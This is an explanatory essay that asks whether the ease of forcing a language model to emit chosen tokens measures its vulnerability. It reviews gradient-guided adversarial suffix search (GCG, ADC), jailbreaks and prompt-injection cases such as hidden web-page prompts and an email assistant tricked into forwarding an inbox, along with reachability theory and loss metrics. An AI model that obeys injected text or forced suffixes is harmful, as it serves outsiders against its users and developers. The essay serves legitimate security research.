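# Forcing Arbitrary Outputs as a Measure of How Controllable a Language Model Is

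## Why forced outputs are proposed as a measure of vulnerability

A large language model is a program that continues text, so anyone who can choose part of that text has some influence on the output. Using computer search, researchers have found inputs, usually gibberish to a human reader, that make a chatbot produce an exact string they picked in advance. The search for such inputs is called token forcing. It succeeds sooner on some models than on others, and the ease of forcing has been proposed as a measure of how exposed a model is to people who want to misuse it. Using it this way relies on three assumptions, any of which could be false.

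### How a model produces a reply

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary V. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every entry in V, namely how likely that token is to come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a longer continuation of H tokens is the product of the single steps:

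$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

To generate text, software repeatedly picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so each input has exactly one output. It can instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input may produce the target output on one try and fail on the next.

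Chatbots work this way too. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used programming library, a conversation is still a single sequence of tokens. A chat template joins the messages and adds markers that show whether the speaker is the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. A last marker usually opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The template also limits what an attacker can do. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can write anything inside their own message but cannot change the markers or the earlier turns. They therefore do not control the final tokens before the reply, which makes an attack harder than in earlier studies that let the attacker write up to the point where generation starts.

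Models first learn by predicting huge amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to decline harmful requests, drawing on example answers and human judgements of which answers are better. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks that attackers can target this training to recover the harmful capabilities. Safety training therefore seems to make harmful text unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it.

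Token forcing works directly on those probabilities. In an invented example, the target is the three tokens "violet seven kettle". After an ordinary question, each might have a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so the chance of all three in a row is around 10⁻¹⁵. The searcher adds a suffix of five tokens, which need not mean anything, to the question. The searcher then uses a program to try replacements for those tokens and keeps the ones that make the target more probable. If the search ends with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.43. Each is above one half, so each target token must be the most probable at its turn, and greedy decoding produces exactly "violet seven kettle". The token-forcing loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the product, has dropped from about 34.5 to 0.84.

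### The attacks that the measure is meant to predict

People misuse models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and wants help that the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of someone with more authority. NIST calls the injection direct if the user types it in against the developer's instructions, and indirect if it sits in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. In the indirect case, the user is honest and may well be the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the subject, tested this by hiding a prompt in the middle of a Wikipedia article for a GPT-4 search assistant to read. Another standard example is an email assistant that opens a malicious message and forwards the whole inbox to the message's sender. NIST attributes the weakness to models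 receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

How much the attacker knows also matters. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in each input token. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which include token probabilities on some services and only text on others. Most forcing experiments are white-box and use models whose weights anyone can download.

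### From altered images to forced text

This problem was first found in computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it assign a wrong label of their choosing. They always found one, and the changes were too small to notice. In their best-known figure, the network labels a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches after such changes. Random noise is far less effective. One network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise that made them hardly readable, while changes found by search, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced classifiers' accuracy to 0%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such inputs as the result of small but intentionally worst-case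 perturbations, and attributed networks' vulnerability to the largely linear way they respond to their input.

Szegedy and colleagues also turned the effect into a score for comparing models. For six small digit classifiers, they reported the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero. It ranged from 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers to 0.14 for a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. They could not compute the smallest distortion exactly and used the best one their optimizer found, so from the start the score depended on how well the optimizer searched as well as on how fragile the model was.

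Text is harder to search than images because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) presented a search that swaps the tokens in a short sequence until the sequence pushes a text model towards a chosen prediction, whatever input it accompanies. Such attacks at first had little success against chat models. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues let two existing attacks change up to 30 tokens, and the better one made the chat model Vicuna produce a chosen toxic word or phrase in at most 8% of attempts. They didn't conclude that Vicuna was robust, because the attacks also failed on cases, constructed by brute force, where a working input was known to exist. A month later Zou and colleagues published a search that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests the shortlist on the model. It got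 Vicuna to reproduce 88 of 100 harmful target strings exactly. The two tests differ in several ways, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the most obvious improvement between them was in the search.

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) asked whether users can push a model into any output it is technically capable of. Their "numbers test", which has no harmful content, required a chat version of Llama 2 to answer with a preselected sequence of random numbers. The model normally opens with an affirmation or a refusal. Its probability of answering with the numbers was 0% on a normal input and 100% after 256 tokens found by search.

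### The case for random targets

Using random tokens as targets is a small step from using random numbers. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote and tested new search algorithms, draws each 10-token target uniformly from the vocabulary and lets the search choose 15 tokens of input. It excludes control tokens and sequences that would split into different tokens if someone typed them as text. Random targets have advantages, even though they look pointless.

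The simplest reason to use forced outputs is that nobody has to judge the result, since the model either produced the ten target tokens or it did not. In jailbreak studies, someone must decide whether an answer is harmful, and the judge is usually another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several of these automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels, for responses from four models under five kinds of attack. The judges were often barely better than chance. Some attacks looked stronger than they were because they produced text that the judge wrongly marked as harmful. One method may make up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make that mistake. The human labelling covered only responses that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample contains many confusing cases, and the judges presumably do better on everyday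 material. A jailbreak success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model and the attack, while checking for an exact match removes the dependence on a judge.

Random targets are also harmless. A laboratory can publish them, and can run thousands of tests without writing or storing dangerous text.

The third advantage, which *Claudini* stresses, is that a random target gives the search almost no help. Once a model has started a famous quotation, it completes the rest almost unaided, and in a jailbreak an opening word of consent can have a similar effect. A random sequence is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the sequence itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten random ones carry about 166 bits of information, and practically all of it has to come from the control input. *Claudini* also took 33 published search methods and removed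 most of the parts that serve only jailbreaking, such as extra weight on the first word of the reply or penalties for refusals, in order to compare the methods on search alone.

One shortcut remains when the control input is longer than the target, because the input can then contain the target along with a request to repeat it. Most of the agents in *Claudini* never found this shortcut, but one running on GPT-5.5 realized within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target itself. Its loss on new targets fell to 0.04, against 2.10 for its best method without the shortcut. The researchers excluded the result from their main comparison, which they could do because they were comparing optimizers. The shortcut is a bigger problem when comparing models, because a model that is good at repeating text on request will be easy to force, and few people would call that ordinary skill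 a vulnerability.

### The argument and its three premises

The case for reading forcing ease as a measure of risk comes down to this:

1. Forcing ease belongs to the model and not to the optimizer.
2. Ease on random targets rises and falls with ease on harmful or injected targets.
3. Real attackers face the same difficulty that the search faces.

Therefore, how easily a model's outputs can be forced tracks its real risk. If a premise is false, this conclusion might still be true by coincidence, for example because ease of forcing and risk both happen to vary with model size, but then measuring model size would work just as well.

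It is uncertain whether ease of forcing is a property of the model, because a successful search proves that a suitable control input exists but a failed one proves very little, as the Vicuna episode shows. Each measurement is therefore a lower bound on how easy the model is to force. These bounds can still be used to compare models if they put the models in the right order. Ease of forcing would look more like a property of the model if unrelated optimizers ranked the same models alike and the ranking held when the searches got far more computation. If the ranking changed with the optimizer, or gaps closed as soon as someone tuned the search to the model that had looked difficult, that would suggest the measure depends on the search. There is already some reason to suspect this, because *Claudini* uses the same loss to grade optimizers, and the loss couldn't distinguish between them if it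 depended on the model alone.

The largest inference in the argument is from random targets to harmful ones, and it has two parts. The first is that models which are harder to force into producing random strings are also harder to force into producing harmful strings. Geiping and colleagues raise the objection that safety training does not cover the harmless digit strings in their numbers test, so forcing these strings may reveal nothing about that training. They answer that the same method also forces profanity and misinformation. This shows that both kinds of forcing are possible, but not that models which resist one kind more also resist the other more. Supporting that claim would require showing that the two kinds of loss rise and fall together across many models, after accounting for size and vocabulary. The clearest evidence against it would be a single model in which safety training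 made harmful targets much harder to force but did not change the difficulty of forcing random ones.

The second part of the premise links a forced string to actual harm. Zou and colleagues chose not to target exact harmful answers in their main attack, because a harmful question has many possible answers and a fixed answer fits only one question. They forced an agreeable opening and left the rest to the model. Even an agreeable opening is an unreliable sign of a jailbreak, according to earlier work by Liao and Sun cited in *SALSA* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial suffixes. A model can also produce the forced text and then return to its usual behavior. In one of the profanity tests by Geiping and colleagues, a Llama 2 model swore as required and then declared the conversation "a safe and respectful space". Exact match counts this as a success. So the premise also needs evidence that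 models that are easy to force go on to give usable harmful help, or carry out an injected instruction, more often than others do.

Carlini and colleagues separate two reasons for studying adversarial inputs. One is to defend against real attackers, and the other is to learn the worst a system can do, as engineers might test a self-driving car in situations nobody would ever stage. Token forcing was developed mainly for the second purpose, but treating it as a measure of vulnerability applies it to the first. Many attackers have no access to gradients. Many also avoid gibberish, because a filter could spot it, and can use role-play, persuasion or repetition instead. Someone who plants an injection in a web page may not even know what the user will ask. Still, inputs found by searching on open models sometimes work on closed ones, and in that case white-box difficulty matters to everyone.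 The premise that forcing measures vulnerability would gain support if models that are hard to force also proved harder to attack with the methods people really use, and lose support if they were easy to persuade in plain English. An attacker needs only the easiest route that works, and token forcing measures the difficulty of one route. Easy forcing is therefore a concern for any model whose attackers can use that route, but difficult forcing is reassuring only if the other routes are difficult too.

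## What it means for a model to be controllable through its input

The claim that an attacker can force a model to produce a certain text has three possible meanings. It may mean that some input of any length would produce the text, that an input short enough to fit in the space the attacker has would produce it, or that the attacker can find such an input with the resources available. These claims can differ enormously in strength. For example, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If exactly one of them works, a short control input exists, but nobody may ever find it. Forcing ease is about how hard it is to find the input. Most of the theory is about whether an input exists and how long it must be, so its theorems apply to forcing ease only indirectly.

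### Reachable outputs

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state by choosing its inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies its definitions to language models. The state of the system is the sequence of tokens so far, and the initial state $x_0$ is the text that the controller cannot change. At each step either the controller or the model adds a token, so the state grows over time, whereas an aircraft's state is a fixed set of variables whose values change. Token forcing steers the model only through its prompt, but *When control meets large language models*, a survey (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), also covers editing a model's parameters and intervening on its internal activations.

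An output $y$ is reachable from $x_0$ if some control input makes the model produce $y$. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the controller simply writes $y$ into the sequence. In their own analysis Bhargava and colleagues also require $y$ to appear immediately after the input. The general definition lets it appear later, which would cover a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Three further definitions build on this one:

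- The reachable set $R(x_0)$ contains every output reachable from $x_0$. If the control input may have at most $k$ tokens, the set becomes $R^k(x_0)$.
- A model is output controllable if, from every initial state, the reachable set contains all token sequences of any length.
- A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of pairs $(x_0, y)$ if $\Pr[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,] \le \epsilon$ for a pair drawn from the collection.

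No real model can meet the definition of output controllability under greedy decoding, because real models limit input length. They therefore have finitely many possible inputs, and for long enough outputs there are more possible outputs than inputs. Researchers can instead estimate the $k$-$\epsilon$ version. A model is 10-0.03 controllable on a collection of pairs if at most 3% of the pairs have no working input of ten tokens or fewer.

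The statistic $\epsilon$ depends on both the model and the collection of targets. The same model can have one $\epsilon$ for random targets and a very different one for harmful targets, and the definition doesn't relate the two. It also depends only on whether a short input exists, not on how hard that input is to find. Since searches miss some working inputs, experiments will usually measure a failure rate higher than the true $\epsilon$.

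### A limit for one attention layer

Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for self-attention, the part of a transformer where information moves between tokens. Transformers are the network design behind most current language models. For each token, the self-attention layer computes a weight for every token in the sequence, scales the weights to add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

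Suppose the sequence contains some imposed tokens and $k$ control tokens, and the controller wants the layer to output a particular vector at each imposed position. Take the imposed token $i$ and compute what the layer would output there without any control tokens. Part of that vector lies along the desired one, and the rest, $\mathbf{Y}_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}$, is perpendicular to it. By the theorem, the desired output is unreachable if, at any imposed position,

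$$\|\mathbf{Y}_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{w\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad w = \exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q \sigma_{\text{key}} M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the total raw weight that token $i$ gives to the imposed tokens, and $w$ is the most raw weight it can give to a single control token. $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the maximum lengths of the control and imposed token vectors, and each $\sigma$ is the most that one of the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector, so $\sigma_v M_u$ is the maximum length of the vector that one control token can contribute. Finally, $d_{\text{key}}$ is the dimension of the vectors that the layer compares.

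To produce exactly the desired vector, the control tokens must cancel the perpendicular part. The imposed tokens contribute $g_i$ times its length in that direction, and $k$ control tokens can contribute at most $k\,w\,\sigma_v M_u$ in the opposite direction. Dividing by $g_i$ gives the inequality. Suppose the perpendicular part has length 3 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.5. Then no input of five tokens or fewer can produce the desired output. The theorem doesn't settle whether six tokens could, because it gives only a condition for failure.

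The theorem does not limit what a whole model can produce. It requires exact vectors, but to generate a chosen token a model only has to score that token higher than all others, and many vectors achieve this. Real models also have many layers. After the first, the vectors at the imposed positions carry information from the control tokens, so the second layer has no fixed imposed state from which to calculate the bound.

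*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for a sizeable range of parameter values, an attention layer on its own cannot produce certain outputs. The same layer can produce every output vector if, as in modern transformers, its input is normalized and the original input is added to its output. A limit on one component can therefore disappear in a larger system. Bhargava and colleagues list extending their analysis to complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

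### Controlling meanings and measurable properties

One might want to control an output's meaning rather than its exact string. In *Taming AI Bots*, an earlier paper, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) excluded most strings because nearly all of them are gibberish. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, so two differently worded refusals can count as the same output. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability and, under further conditions, with near certainty.

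A jailbreaker's goal is closer to a meaning than to an exact string, since any wording of the harmful answer will do. But restricting the theory to meanings also excludes random targets and nonsense suffixes, so it doesn't directly support a test that uses random tokens. Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction makes the results hard to apply in practice, and they keep meaningless text in their own framework.

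Soatto and colleagues conclude that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot anywhere, and also that its designer could build in safeguards, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies this idea, using the same mathematics as the attacker. It works backwards from harmful replies to the prompts and partial replies that inevitably lead to them, so that a defender can intervene before the model reaches that point.

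In *GenCtrl* the person in control is an ordinary user, and the worry is that they have too little control. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked whether users can get a measurable property that they request, such as a text's formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is reachable from a given conversation opening if some user input leads to it, and the controllable set contains the values reachable from nearly every opening. To estimate the reachable set for one opening, they sort the possible values into $N$ bins, sample user inputs from a chosen distribution, and record which bins come up. The estimate includes every bin with a probability of at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the number of samples $m$ satisfies

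$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ set to 0.05, 104 samples are enough. Repeating the sampling for many openings and keeping only the bins that appear for every opening gives an estimate of the controllable set. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works.

The models did poorly on these simple requests. In the formality test, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters had five turns to reach the requested level. After each attempt, the user's message gave its score and said whether it was too formal or too informal. None of the three could reach the whole scale from nearly all openings. With five worked examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so, though they often overshot the target on the way, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing text of a requested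 length but bad at matching a requested formality. Control improved with size among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Cheng and colleagues call controllability fragile, meaning that it depends heavily on the model, the task and how the user asks.

This is consistent with optimizers easily forcing arbitrary strings, because the two lines of work allow different inputs. *GenCtrl* samples sensible requests, and its guarantee ignores any result that comes up with probability below $p$. Such sampling misses the kind of suffix that takes thousands of search steps to find. A model could therefore fail to follow a request for formal prose but still produce it after the right string of nonsense.

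The method also does not scale to exact text. Since $m$ must be at least $N$, testing all ten-token outputs would take around 10⁴⁷ samples. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coarser bins instead, for instance "safe" and "unsafe". If no sampled output fell in the unsafe bin, the guarantee would cover only people who write the kind of prompts the tester sampled.

### How many targets a short input can reach

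Some limits apply to every model because they follow from counting. Fix the context and use greedy decoding, so that each control input has exactly one output. Let $V$ stand for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are $V^L$ control inputs of $L$ tokens, so they can lead to at most $V^L$ different outputs, while the number of possible $T$-token targets is $V^T$. When $L$ is smaller than $T$, the share of targets that these inputs can reach is at most

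$$\frac{V^L}{V^T} = V^{L-T}$$

For $V = 50{,}000$, $T = 10$ and $L = 8$, there are about $3.9 \times 10^{37}$ inputs and $9.8 \times 10^{46}$ targets, so at most one target in 2.5 billion is reachable. A search for an eight-token input that produces a randomly drawn ten-token target will almost certainly fail, whatever the model or optimizer. Allowing shorter inputs too raises the limit by only 0.002%.

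The limit still holds when the model samples randomly instead of decoding greedily. For a given input, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so at most $1/q$ targets can each have a probability of at least $q$. The share of targets that some input can raise to probability $q$ is therefore at most $V^{L-T}/q$. In the example, no more than about one target in 760 can have a token-forcing loss below 15, and a loss of 15 is still very far from success. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a version of this result for transformers. If the prompt is short enough relative to the answer, at least one answer has a loss that no such prompt can bring below a given value.

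The counting limit matters for designing a test, but it cannot rank models, because vocabulary size is the only property of a model in the formula. If a tester sets $L$ below $T$, the results will mostly reflect this limit. *Claudini* avoids the problem because its inputs are longer than its targets.

Once $L$ is at least $T$, the counting argument no longer rules out reaching every target, but it doesn't guarantee it either. If a model assigned outputs to inputs completely at random, inputs as long as the target would reach about 63% of all targets, and inputs one token longer would reach practically all of them. Real models spread their outputs less evenly, since huge numbers of inputs lead to the same few ordinary replies. Bhargava and colleagues allowed ten control tokens to force a single target token, with targets drawn from across one model's whole likelihood ranking. They still failed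 on more than half of the targets, although their search may have missed inputs that work.

The limit also doesn't protect any particular target. It restricts only the share of all strings that are reachable, and nearly all strings are nonsense. The reachable strings could include every harmful opening sentence an attacker might want, and quite likely do, because the model already gives fluent text a much higher probability than nonsense.

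Length also matters because of how attention works. Yu and colleagues prove that for any given transformer, a control input much shorter than the target hardly changes the average loss per target token, provided the target is long enough, because its influence fades over the later part of the output. When the control input is much longer than both the question and the answer, the question has little effect. If such an input produces a certain answer to one question, the loss for that answer is nearly the same with any other question that has the same length and last token. Both results concern extreme lengths and give no figure for a ten-token target on a real model.

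### Proofs that a working input exists

Two groups have argued that safety training cannot rule out harmful outputs, because there is always an input that produces them. They mean different things by "input" and share few assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider kinds of behavior, such as being rude or spreading false information. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1-\alpha$. Text from the bad component makes the bad component more likely to be the source of what comes next, in the same way that several rude sentences make a reader expect another. The evidence grows by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average, where $\beta$ measures how easily one can tell the components apart. A prompt of

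$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is then enough to make the whole model behave as badly as its bad component, to within a margin $\epsilon$ on a behavior score from −1 to 1.

This result is alarming because the length of prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 18 to 30 and $\beta$ is 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. If further safety training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 0.7 of a sentence more. Training might even help the attacker by making the two components easier to tell apart. Their estimate of $\beta$ was five times higher for a safety-trained model than for one with pretraining only, but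 they offer this explanation only as a conjecture. They also tested the mechanism on a chat version of Llama 2, using text from a copy that they had trained to behave badly. The model's behavior changed after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

The theorem covers real tokens, and its prompts are ordinary prose that someone could write, but its assumption about the model is more doubtful. The proof requires the model to have a component that can be reliably told apart from the rest and that keeps behaving badly after any prompt. People sometimes leave out this requirement and summarize the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behavior with non-zero probability. That would include every string, since language models give every string some non-zero probability. Such a component is plausible for rudeness, which has plenty of examples in the training data. It is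 hard to see what the component would be for a random ten-token string, so the theorem does not show that token forcing works.

Jiang and Haghtalab do cover arbitrary outputs, using an assumption about inputs that real attackers rarely satisfy. They ask whether a network is surjective, which means that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. A typical transformer layer takes an input vector $x$, normalizes it, applies some function $f$, and adds $x$ back:

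$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

A layer that outputs $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ produces a desired output $y$ when $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. Normalization keeps vectors within a fixed size, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded. The right-hand side is therefore a continuous function of $x$ that maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this function has a fixed point, which is the required input. The argument works for any continuous $f$, regardless of how the layer was trained. It also extends to a stack of layers, since each layer can produce any input to the next.

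Jiang and Haghtalab tested this on GPT-2 by adjusting input vectors until the final layer gave the desired words. It worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token. The targets were 20 sentences from newspaper articles published after GPT-2's training and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. The task was much easier than token forcing for two reasons. The inputs were soft tokens, which are vectors that need not correspond to any text. The experimenters also had one free vector for each word of output and read all the words from a single pass through the network. In normal use, a chatbot feeds each token it generates back into itself, and an attacker has no control over those inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt attacks in this setting.

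They also prove that surjectivity fails when the model feeds its own output vector back in as the next input, because the second output vector then always lies within a fixed distance of the first. This does not rule out any particular pair of tokens, because a token only needs the highest score to be generated, and two nearby vectors can favor different tokens. Neither theorem shows which texts are reachable with real prompts and step-by-step generation.

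Other work confirms the large gap between soft and real inputs. *Steering* a model means changing its internal activations directly while it runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that this almost always puts a model into internal states that no real prompt can produce. Steering a model towards harmful text therefore does not prove that a prompt could produce the same text, though one still might, since many internal states lead to the same next token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that even soft tokens only partly overcome the constraints that pretraining places on what a prompt can do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concerns a separate property, that different prompts lead to different internal states. This property would help someone recover a prompt from the model's internal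 states, but it does not imply that every output has a prompt that produces it.

### The cost of finding the input

Even when a short input of real tokens exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt within a given length limit makes a transformer produce an exact output under greedy decoding is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. They prove this by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a type known to be hard into a transformer for which finding the prompt amounts to solving the puzzle.

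This should give defenders little comfort, because it shows only that some transformers, which a mathematician designed for the purpose, are hard to search. A model trained on human text may be far easier. Jiang and Haghtalab add that an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful requests, and that the number of jailbreaks in circulation suggests computation is rarely the obstacle. Theory thus leaves almost entirely open how easily outputs can be forced, so the only way to learn how much computation a search takes on a trained model is to run one.

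### A model that repeats whatever it is told

Even a perfect measurement of the effort needed to find an input would not solve the problem behind the repetition shortcut in *Claudini*. The extreme case is a model that always obeys a request to repeat a text exactly. If the request takes five tokens, then $T + 5$ control tokens are enough to force any $T$-token target from any context. The model is therefore $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with $\epsilon$ equal to zero on targets of up to $k - 5$ tokens. The counting limit does not rule this out, because the input is longer than the target, and finding the input requires no search. The model is as controllable as possible in all three senses, even though it is only following a harmless instruction.

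At the other extreme is a model that answers every input with the same sentence. Its reachable set contains only that sentence, so no optimizer can force any other output, but the model is useless. If the sentence were harmful, the least controllable model possible would still give a harmful answer to every input. Jiang and Haghtalab similarly note that a model unable to produce every output may still be able to produce every harmful one.

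Banning control inputs that contain the target would not fix the measure. An instruction can also give the text backwards, in a simple code, or in another language, and a capable model will recover it. No clear line separates copying a text from working it out, so a ban would exclude verbatim copying but still count cases where the model decodes the target as instructed.

A "repeat after me" attack makes a model output text that the attacker already has, so, as Jiang and Haghtalab observe, it cannot extract dangerous information that the attacker lacks. They describe two situations in which forcing a known text is still a real threat. In one, the known text is only the agreeable opening of a jailbreak, and the model continues with information that the attacker did not have. In the other, the output is itself an action. Someone who wants a drone to hit an object may know the exact trajectory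 and need only make the controller output it. Similarly, an attacker who wants an email assistant to forward the inbox knows the exact command.

The same request to repeat a text can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on where it comes from. If a user types it, a model that complies is working as intended. If the developer has told the model to discuss only cooking, a user who gets it to repeat a political speech has overridden the developer. If the request is in a web page and the text is a command to send the user's files to a stranger, an outsider who gets the model to comply has taken over the user's assistant. The tokens and the reachable set may be almost the same in all three cases.

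The definitions cannot distinguish these cases because they include an initial state and a control input, but not who wrote each or whose instructions the model should follow. Bhargava and colleagues treat the position of the control input, before or after the fixed text, as a design decision. For security, it matters a great deal whether that input is the developer's system prompt or a paragraph from a stranger's website, because risk depends on who controls the model and against whose wishes. A good assistant is easy for its user and developer to control but hard for the author of a web page to control. Under a forcing score that doesn't account for this difference, being easy for the user and developer to control would count as a fault.

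## How the ease of forcing is measured

Theory does not establish how much work it takes to find an input that forces a trained model to produce a given output, so researchers run searches and measure the results. They can measure the loss remaining after a fixed amount of computation, the share of targets that the model reproduces exactly, the length of the shortest input that works, the number of input tokens per output token, or the computation used before the first success. Two models may rank differently depending on the measure, and every measure depends on the search as well as the model.

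### What a loss means

Most searches try to reduce the token-forcing loss. If $x_0$ is the fixed text, $u$ the control input and $y$ a target of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(y_i \mid x_0, u, y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens. One pass through the model therefore gives all $T$ terms, and a search can score an input without generating any text. Dividing $\mathcal{L}$ by $T$ gives the mean loss per token, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$. Either number gives back the probability of the whole target:

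$$p(y) = e^{-\mathcal{L}} = e^{-T\bar{\mathcal{L}}}$$

For a 10-token target, a total loss of 2 means the model gives the target a probability of about 14%, while an average loss of 2 per token means a probability of about two in a billion.

*Claudini* defines the loss as a sum but reports numbers that must be means, so the two are easy to confuse. Its pseudocode for two of the best methods averages over the target tokens, and the size of the reported losses also fits a mean. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ per token, or 104 for ten tokens. The weakest search method in *Claudini* finished at 14.6 on Llama 2. If that were a total, the model would be giving each target token a probability of about 23%, which is far too high for the weakest method. If it is a mean, the model gives the target a lower probability than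 uniform guessing would, as expected when the model strongly favors other tokens and the search has barely changed that.

A low loss does not guarantee that the model produces the target. Under greedy decoding, each target token only has to be more probable than every alternative. If all ten tokens of a target meet this condition with a probability of 0.3, the mean loss is 1.20 and the model produces the target. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 but the tenth has 0.05 and another token is more probable, the mean loss is only 0.31 but the output is wrong. The loss alone guarantees success only when its total over all tokens is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, since every token must then have a probability above one half.

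An average over many targets also doesn't show how much the losses vary. One of the best methods in *Claudini* had an average loss of 0.26 on one model, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Losses cannot be negative, so this probably means that most targets were almost solved and a few were far from solved.

The exact-match rate avoids these problems by counting only complete successes, but it treats an output that misses the target by one token the same as one that is nowhere close. On hard targets, every model may therefore score zero. The rate also depends on the decoding method. A target with a mean loss of 0.26 has a probability of 7%, so a model that samples its output would need about 13 tries on average to produce it, even if greedy decoding produces it every time.

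### How a gradient-guided search works

Zou and colleagues published the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search in 2023, and many later methods are variants of it. GCG starts with random control tokens and improves them one at a time.

A model turns each input token into a vector before doing anything else with it. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the vector at every position $i$. If the current token at that position has the vector $e_{u_i}$, then replacing it with a token $v$ should change the loss by about

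$$(e_v - e_{u_i})^\top g_i$$

This formula ranks every possible swap at every position with very little compute. The ranking is rough because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to make a shortlist. It picks some swaps from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each resulting input, keeps the input with the lowest loss, and repeats.

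A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at an input where every swap makes the result worse, even though changing two tokens together would help. Other methods, such as ADC, which *Claudini* tested, don't move between whole tokens. ADC gives each position a weighted mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, adjusts the weights smoothly, and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The two kinds of method can get stuck in different places on the same model.

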